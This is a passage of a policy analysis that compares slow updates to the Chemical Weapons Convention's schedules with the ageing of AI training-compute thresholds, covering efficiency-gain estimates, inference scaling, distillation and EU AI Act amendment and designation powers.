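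Members appear to have neither formally proposed nor adopted another change to the schedules since 2020. The Salisbury attack led to an amendment, but the poisoning of Navalny did not, even though it revealed a more specific omission that would have been easier to correct. One reason may be that many governments did not see longer lists as the answer. Kelle, writing in 2022, accepted that more entries might help inspectors catch up with a newly identified agent, but mainly recommended that members reaffirm the general-purpose criterion and make clear that it covers assassinations as well as wars. Political conditions had also worsened. A new proposal would have needed either Russia's consent or an open vote, at a time when dozens of members were accusing Russia of using Novichok agents.

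### Chemicals that AI might design

The families that Costanzi and Koblentz want to add have been known for years, but AI could also help somebody design a poison that nobody has described. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board, warns that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It discusses a study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers did not make or test these molecules, and much more is needed to turn a prediction of toxicity into a usable weapon. Even so, there are far too many candidates for governments to consider each one in its own proposal and Council meeting. Listing broad families would cover more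 of them, but only relatives of chemicals that somebody has already thought to list.

The working group recommends that OPCW staff explore using similar tools for defence, to map chemicals closely related to known agents, predict how toxic and how detectable they are, and look for "blind spots" in the inspection system. This could give the OPCW earlier warning than it had about the Novichok agents. It would also bring back an old difficulty, because a map of unlisted poisons would be dangerous to publish, and adding those poisons to the schedules would reveal at least part of it.

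None of the group's 16 recommendations would change the schedules or the procedure for revising them. The group does recommend two new lists that OPCW staff could update without using Article XV. One would cover companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, so that staff could approach them about the risks. The other would describe signs of possible AI misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. The group calls this list "a living resource" that should change as capabilities change. Staff could revise both lists much more easily than the schedules, partly because neither would create duties like those the schedules impose.

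### What was lost while the agents were unlisted

Arguably, the gap in the schedules mattered little, because the Convention had always banned poisoning people with Novichok agents, even when they weren't on Schedule 1. Much of what happened after Salisbury supports this view. While the agent was still unlisted, the OPCW investigated it, and Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

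A later accusation against Russia depended on the general-purpose criterion in the same way. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that Russia had killed him with epibatidine, a toxin found in the skin of some South American frogs. According to Lawless's Associated Press report, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*, they said laboratory analysis had "conclusively confirmed" its presence in samples from his body. Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules, but the five governments reported Russia to the OPCW for breaking the Convention.

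Russia denied the accusation and also disputed the OPCW's right to discuss it. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) quotes its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, as saying that such toxins come under the separate treaty on biological weapons. The argument is weak because ricin and saxitoxin are also toxins and have been on Schedule 1 from the start. According to Rampling, the Director-General confirmed that the Convention covers epibatidine. But if epibatidine had been listed, Russia could hardly have made this argument, and the accusing governments would not have needed the Director-General to settle it.

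The absence of an agent from the schedules matters most before an attack. A state must declare its planned work with Schedule 1 chemicals each year, so inspectors who find an undeclared facility have evidence of a breach without having to prove what anyone meant to do with the chemical. For an unlisted agent, an accuser has to show that its holder had no permitted purpose, which is much harder. A government determined to cheat can still lie about a listed agent, and Costanzi and Koblentz point out that laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration and inspection. An assassin would need far less than that. Listing therefore makes a large secret programme riskier, but offers only modest protection against a small one.

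The gap is easier to blame for the lack of reference data, because such data are useful even when a government lies. Britain identified the Salisbury agent itself, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed its finding. A country without a specialist laboratory would have depended much more on outside help, and the Board had warned in 2012 that the OPCW's own preparations for unlisted chemicals were weak. Better information on detection, decontamination and emergency care appeared after 2018, although the attack may have encouraged that research as much as the listing did.

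The delay may also have made some evidence unavailable. Members do not have to declare a site that once worked with the newly listed agents if they have already dismantled it. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the Shikhany research centre, citing the end of its official programme to destroy chemical weapons. It had more than two years to finish the demolition before the new entries took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if it did, it never had to declare the site.

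## How fast does a compute threshold go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Engineers keep finding methods that need less computation, so a developer can eventually train a model with a given dangerous ability without reaching the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Developers also spend more on computation every year, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are far behind the best, which is a reason to raise it.

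Sarin is as poisonous now as when the treaty's drafters listed it, and the chemical schedules go out of date only when somebody finds or uses a chemical they omit. A compute threshold loses accuracy continuously, even if no developer is trying to avoid it, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. How long a regulator can safely leave the threshold unchanged depends heavily on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of that gain differ by a factor of twenty.

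### How a safety margin runs out

Suppose that when lawmakers set a threshold, it takes C0 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability. If better methods divide that amount by g every year, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C0 × g^(−t)

With g = 3, for example, a model that needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start would need 3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after two.

The safety margin, m, is C0 divided by the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the ability at first takes 10^26, the margin is 10, and the first model with that ability will cross the threshold easily. The margin runs out when the compute needed has fallen to the threshold itself, which happens when g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives the time this takes:

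t = ln m / ln g

The time a margin lasts grows with its logarithm, so a hundredfold margin lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. A wider margin also requires a lower threshold, which means the regulator has to examine more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) show in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that at the end of 2023, four notable models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, 19 had used more than 10^24, and 54 had used more than 10^23.

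Nobody knows C0 for the abilities that worry lawmakers, so the formula gives the speed at which a margin shrinks, but not whether there was a margin to begin with. Researchers can at least estimate g. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

### Where the estimates come from

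Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, arrived at the figure of about 3. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted text from standard collections. They started from a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is a model's error, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more each year, as if better methods were adding parameters and data, and searched for the growth rates that best fitted the results. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates together give the gain in compute efficiency.

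They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.4. Later writers round it to 3. The study covers only a model's main training run. It leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning, and it stops before developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering.

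The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have proposed an international agreement to limit training compute. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls after a model first reaches it. This is close to a regulator's question of when a dangerous ability will come within reach of models below the threshold.

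Scher combined compute estimates for about 80 models released between 2023 and 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, in steps of five points, Scher took the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute and fitted a line through them. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed. The average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which is the source of the 60 in the title.

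The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, and a single unusual model can greatly change a rate. The trend line for the highest rate began with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute. Scher concedes that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model lowers the average rate to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

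Comparing two models gives a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and used about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls roughly 40-fold a year, but this estimate rests on a single pair that Scher chose.

A critic of the analysis objected that developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models get part of their scores from extra computation when they answer. Both effects would make the gains in training look larger than they are. The critic still agreed that 3 was too low, and expected the training compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold over the next year.

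*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks AI trends), gives a figure in between. Its author, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Researchers mostly work backwards from models that companies have released, and many companies do not disclose training compute. Models also soon get nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, which makes it useless for measuring long trends. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false", and a critic has argued that the true rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated.

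Some other figures are close to the original 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also cites an estimate of 3, which researchers derived from the falling price of using openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Predicting text from Wikipedia is very different from the abilities a threshold is meant to detect, while coding and reasoning benchmarks are somewhat closer to them. The higher estimates also include improvements made after the main training run, which help dangerous models as much as harmless ones. A regulator would therefore do better to plan for about 10 than for 3, though the true figure could be several times lower or higher.

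### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models seems to have changed. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, the methods behind the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Some may also come from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs.

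Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, and adding published estimates for untested changes still left the total below 100. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly the same period.

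Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found a likely explanation for much of the difference. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had replaced an older one called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other large change was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data.

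They extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that level, they estimated that all the changes together had made training 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, or about 2.1 times as efficient each year. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The study extrapolates a long way. The largest model in its experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred thousand times less than the budgets in question. The study also leaves out fine-tuning and reasoning, and relies on other people's estimates for the effect of better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. The experiments make that plausible but are too small to settle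 it.

If it is true, g depends on which older methods one compares with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the model at a time, that grow larger every year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so there is no yearly gain.

For a regulator, the right baseline is the methods developers were using when lawmakers set the threshold. Developers had adopted the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling by the time the European Union chose 10^25 FLOP, so C0 already reflects those savings. An average that goes back to 2012 could therefore overstate how fast the European threshold is losing its margin. Scher's data avoid this problem because they begin in 2023, but they show faster gains. If those gains are real, they must come from something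 newer, such as better data or training in reasoning.

Scale also affects how far the compute needed can fall. Barnett warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. An A100, the data-centre chip in Heim and Koessler's example, performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. Under the formula with g = 10, the compute needed to train a model falls from 10^25 FLOP to that level in three years. But if efficiency gains are smaller in small training runs, g shrinks as the compute needed falls, and the fall takes longer. Ho and colleagues had already cautioned that their results were not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. The formula is therefore more reliable for the first tenfold fall than for a thousandfold fall.

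Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, since developers could not use, or even discover, the methods that work best at large scale. That might help an agreement that banned training runs above a certain size, the kind of rule Barnett discusses. The European threshold does not ban any training runs, so it would not slow progress this way.

### What 600 days would do to a threshold

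The contested change to the chemical schedules took 600 days. The table shows how far the compute needed for a given ability would fall if regulators took that long to change a compute threshold, and how long a tenfold margin would last.

| Estimate | g | Fall over 600 days | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3-fold | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 6-fold | 25 months |
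| Epoch AI newsletter | 10 | 44-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20 | 140-fold | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 830-fold | 7 months |

If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP on the day of the proposal and the threshold is 10^25, then at g = 3 it still needs about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the change takes effect, so the old threshold has covered it throughout. At g = 10, it needs only 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP by then, and for almost eight months developers have been able to build a model with that ability without crossing the threshold. At g = 60, it needs 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and they have been able to do so for about 13 months.

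An uncontested procedure would help only if g is low. The schedules' default route takes 360 days, and in that time the compute needed falls by almost a factor of g. At g = 10, that uses up nearly all of a tenfold margin. These figures also assume that somebody proposes a change before any of the margin is gone. With the Novichok agents, governments took far longer to propose a change than to act on the proposal.

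### How rising budgets lengthen the list

Better methods let some models fall below a threshold, but larger budgets push others over it. No notable model had reached 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2022. Epoch AI has now identified 33 publicly known models that it estimates used at least that much, and another 22 that may have. Its list ends around mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. The largest model with a numerical estimate, Grok 3, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the European threshold.

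Even this count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It becomes less reliable over time because newer models reach the same scores with less compute, so Epoch AI chose not to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Regulators can ask developers for the actual figure, but outsiders checking whether a company should have notified regulators about its model often have only estimates like these.

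Kumar and Manning forecast how the list will grow. They assumed the total compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

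| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's model put the number of AI models above 10^25 FLOP at 23 for the end of 2024, and the actual count was 24. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33, about halfway from there to the 45 forecast for the end of the year. This is only a weak test of the forecast, because Epoch AI had already counted about 30 when Kumar and Manning published it in April 2025.

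The forecast also counts a different set of models from the one European law covers. It includes some that developers may offer only in China, and leaves out modified versions that might have to meet the same duties. It probably misses some less prominent models, since the underlying database includes only models notable for their cost, popularity, performance or influence.

More recent figures suggest that budgets are still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning had assumed that the world's stock of computing power for AI would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, and that developers would use a rising share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026,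 compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Not all of that pays for training, since a company also needs computing power to serve its customers.

One response would be to raise the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, contrasts the fixed European figure with training compute that has doubled about every six months for the leading models, and cites a recommendation to move the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecasts show how long the relief would last. They expect 47 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2027, about as many as they expected above 10^25 by the end of 2025. A tenfold increase would therefore buy the regulator about two years. (By contrast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest would stay at about 15 a year.)

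Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a somewhat different method. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure could be as low as 61 if investment stalls or as high as 528 if it booms. Even 61 models would be a lot for a rule meant to single out a few exceptional ones.

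A longer list does not by itself mean that the threshold is too low. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be far behind the best, but it is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. Even at g = 3, three years of better methods would make 10^25 FLOP in 2026 equivalent to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Lawmakers who thought in 2023 that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP deserved scrutiny have more reason to scrutinise one now, unless experience has shown that such models are harmless.

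Kumar and Manning make the related point that the choice of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the best models. If the danger depends on absolute capability, the growing list is mainly a problem of staff and money, and raising the threshold to shorten it would be risky. A tenfold increase would remove as much of the safety margin in one day as rising efficiency would in 7 to 25 months.

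## When does training compute stop being the right thing to measure?

A regulator can lower the threshold if developers learn to train a dangerous model with less compute, but that doesn't help when the model's abilities come from something the regulator isn't counting. A model may do more computing each time it answers, learn from a larger model's outputs, build on a model somebody else trained, or use a new design that gets far more out of each operation. When the thresholds were new, Hooker (2024) warned of all four in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* and concluded that the thresholds were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". The evidence since then is mixed. Training compute is still a good guide to which models are the most capable, but a poor guide to whether a model below the threshold can do something dangerous.

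The broad family entries in the chemical schedules have a similar limit. Members could widen the Novichok entries to cover more related chemicals, but no sensible widening would have covered unrelated poisons such as the carbamates or epibatidine. Raising or lowering a compute threshold likewise changes how many models with large training runs the rule covers, but a new source of capability needs its own rule.

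### More computation per answer

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers or acts, after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to increase it. In sequential scaling, the model reasons for longer or revises its own work. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and then it or another program picks the best or most common answer. Neither changes the model's parameters, so its training compute stays the same.

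In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much difference this makes by giving models far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. They raised the limit per attempt from 1 million tokens to 10 million on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), and from 64,000 to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields). Performance on both tests kept improving well beyond the usual limits, and higher limits also helped substantially in hacking tests. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the high limits, so a test with a low limit may increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

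Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Two copies of the model then attempt a FrontierMath problem, one using the usual 1 million tokens and the other using 10 million. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a rule of thumb, based on earlier studies, that ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much training compute. By that rule, the second copy would perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, although the training compute counted under the law would still be 6 × 10^24 FLOP for both copies.

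Adding inference compute to the total would not fix this. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the second copy uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP on its problem, or one three-millionth of its training compute. The inference compute for all users together can exceed the training compute, but that total mostly measures how popular a model is.

Ord's rule is only approximate, and extra inference helps some models more than others. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, explains that a model that is too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures, while a very strong one has little left to gain. Models between these extremes gain the most. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and in one version of the experiment they told the model whether each answer was right and let it keep trying. Most users can't provide that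 feedback, although a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

Many techniques also stop helping after a certain point. Ord imagines a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matching one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute, but notes that older models probably couldn't make good use of that much. But developers were raising that limit quickly. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

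### What the European total includes

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate models in use, describes the compute thresholds in the EU, the revoked 2023 US executive order and Britain's emerging code as "silent" on inference. This is true of inference after a model's release, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to count some inference that takes place before release.

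The Commission's guidelines build on a recital to the AI Act that covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private training data, even for samples that they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

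| Computation | Should the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Generating training data that is publicly available | No |
| Training separate models that grade answers during training | No |
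| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Answering users after release | Not mentioned |

The same kind of computation may or may not count as training compute, depending on whether it happens before or after a model's release. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by playing thousands of games against itself, using a search that looked many moves ahead. Its developers trained it to predict the results of that search without doing the search, then repeated the process. A company that improved a general-purpose model this way would have to count the computation spent on the search, but nobody would have to count equally long reasoning that a customer paid for after the model's release.

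Once a model is above the threshold, its provider must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use, so the law takes some account of inference. The law leaves a gap for models below the threshold, because longer reasoning does not bring them any closer to it. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities.

Lawmakers could try to regulate inference directly, but Ord points out that this would regulate dangerous uses rather than dangerous models, which the present thresholds target. Ord also considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Most leading AI companies now offer reasoning models, so this would come close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

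Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself, and checking individual queries would intrude on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from worked solutions that the larger one needed extensive training to produce, so it can reach a given level of capability with much less training of its own. Its training compute therefore understates what it can do.

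Under the guidelines, the student's developer counts the compute used to train the student and to generate any private outputs, but need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Including the teacher's training compute would be awkward, since an outside developer often doesn't know how much was used. The full amount would also be added to the student's total even if the student had learned very little from the teacher.

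The law firm DLA Piper wrote in its summary of the guidelines that the developer of a distilled model must take into account the compute used to create the original, but the annex on counting compute clearly excludes it. However, the main text treats everything a company does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. A company that distils its own model may therefore find that its duties for the larger model also apply to the smaller one. The exclusion leaves the clearest gap when a different company trains the smaller model.

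### Building on existing models

Developers often release a model partway through its development, and others then train it further. Hooker warned in 2024 that this would make it hard to add up the compute from every stage, and that the rules at the time did not specify how. Under the guidelines, developers who reuse or merge existing parameters should now include the compute used to produce them. Operations count the same at any numerical precision, and the guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in the estimate.

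These rules leave a gap for companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 10^25 FLOP, which equals the threshold for an entire model. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

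DLA Piper has seen institutions substantially change what a model can do by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original compute. The underlying legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, so a modification that used less compute could in principle meet that test. But the company that modified the model would have to test it to find out, and the compute figure would give the company no reason to do so. The original developer still has duties, but if it has published the parameters, it may never learn of the change.

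Ansari's earlier study of hardware controls found that the EU, the US and Britain had no independent technical way to verify the training compute a developer reported, or to confirm that the developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

### New designs

A developer can count every training operation correctly and still report a misleading total if a new architecture gets more capability from each operation, as the Transformer did when it replaced the LSTM. Hooker argues that another such change could make any existing threshold irrelevant, and expects one because today's networks learn so inefficiently. They usually see every training example the same number of times, so they learn common patterns early and spend much of their remaining compute on rare ones.

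A sudden change in model design is harder to handle than gradual efficiency gains, because old and new designs will be in use together. If a new design needs only a hundredth of the compute to reach a dangerous level of capability, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss dangerous models that use it. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would catch them, but also many weaker models of the old design. The regulator could set a separate threshold for each design, but would then have to define the designs precisely enough for officials to tell them apart.

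American regulators ran into a similar problem when they set separate thresholds for different kinds of data. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reported that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had used six times that many without appearing much riskier than earlier models. Some broader models could also work with biological sequences but probably did not count as biological models under the order.

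### How the critique and the reply have fared

Much of Hooker's 2024 evidence against compute thresholds came from small models that had overtaken large ones. In about two years, the best scores on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by size, not by training compute. A model half as large uses as much compute if its developer trains it on twice as much data.

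Hooker's warning about inference has held up better. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, later the same year, and the results from McFadyen and colleagues show how much a fixed training compute figure can now leave out. The Commission's guidelines have since settled several of Hooker's questions about counting compute, but not the one about inference.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute should be only a first filter. This answers well the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because capability tests can later clear them. It answers less well the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, since those may never be tested. The Commission counts more than the main training run, against Heim and Koessler's advice, and its broader count is better suited to models that learn from data written by other models.

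The best evidence on how well training compute works as a filter is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper compares the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the top models, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. But even after the analysis allowed for release date and developer, some models used their compute about 40 times as efficiently as others. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

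*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also gives the filter some support, finding that the best score attainable with a given amount of compute stayed fairly stable over time on four of six tasks. These results make it hard to accept Ansari's claim that the link between training compute and capability is now "empirically false at the frontier". They also count against Ord's suggestion that training runs might have stopped growing at about the scale of GPT-4, since developers have gone well beyond that while also increasing inference. However, the data from Mertens and colleagues end in early 2025, and their compute figures are based only on model size and the amount of training data, so any benefit from longer reasoning would appear as an unexplained difference between models.

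How much these failures matter depends on whether a regulator is looking for a new danger or a known one. A new danger will probably appear first in the most capable models, and a compute threshold is still good at finding those. Once the danger is known, it can spread to smaller models through distillation, fine-tuning and longer reasoning, and the threshold will miss more and more of them. The Commission can designate those models one at a time, but only after somebody has tested them, even though their training compute gave no reason to.

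## Have governments kept their AI thresholds current?

No government appears to have changed its compute threshold since setting it. The two main figures, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in American law, both date from late 2023, months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. The European Commission can change its figure within a few months without new legislation, but has not done so. In California, a state department can only advise the legislature to act.

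### The European Commission's power to amend

The EU expected the AI Act's threshold to change. *Recital 111* in the European Commission's online text describes it as an "initial threshold" and calls for later adjustments to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review.

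*Article 97* in the same European Commission text sets out the procedure. The Commission must consult experts named by each member state before it adopts a delegated act. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. Either institution can object within three months, or extend that period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both tell the Commission they will not object.

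Under the EU's treaties, blocking a change requires an objection from a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. A single government therefore cannot delay a change the way Russia delayed the Novichok entries.

This procedure is probably fast enough. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, that compute falls by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. A tenfold safety margin would cover even the six-month drop. But consultation and drafting take extra time, and Article 97 does not limit how long the Commission may spend on them.

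The Commission has been considering a change since at least mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September about its plans. In October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports by outside experts on classifying AI models, including one on training compute thresholds (*New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025).

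In early February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one.

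Two obvious opportunities to change the threshold then passed without a change. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to make the Act simpler to apply. They revised Article 97 to give the Commission power over some other parts of the Act, but left the threshold in Article 51 at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of these wider reforms because it could change the figure by itself.

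The other occasion was 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most advanced models. Providers had already been required to comply for a year, but without risking a fine. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) explains that the Commission can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. An outdated threshold therefore has more serious consequences than before for a company it wrongly covers.

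The Commission does not appear to have published even a draft change since then. By 5 December 2026, 443 days had passed since its planned briefing to member states. An uncontested change to the chemical schedules takes less time than that from start to finish.

### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold without changing the threshold itself. Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's text, it weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. It also considers how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. Six months after a designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

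There is no sign that the Commission has designated any model this way. For most of the period it was poorly equipped to do so. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it appointed the scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, only in June 2026, ten months after the rules began to apply. Nobody could issue an alert before then. Until August the Commission also could not force a provider to hand over a model for testing, so a designation would have had to rest on public evidence or the provider's cooperation. The February note gave work on the systemic-risk criteria lower priority, though LexisNexis adds that this may not have ruled out action in 2026.

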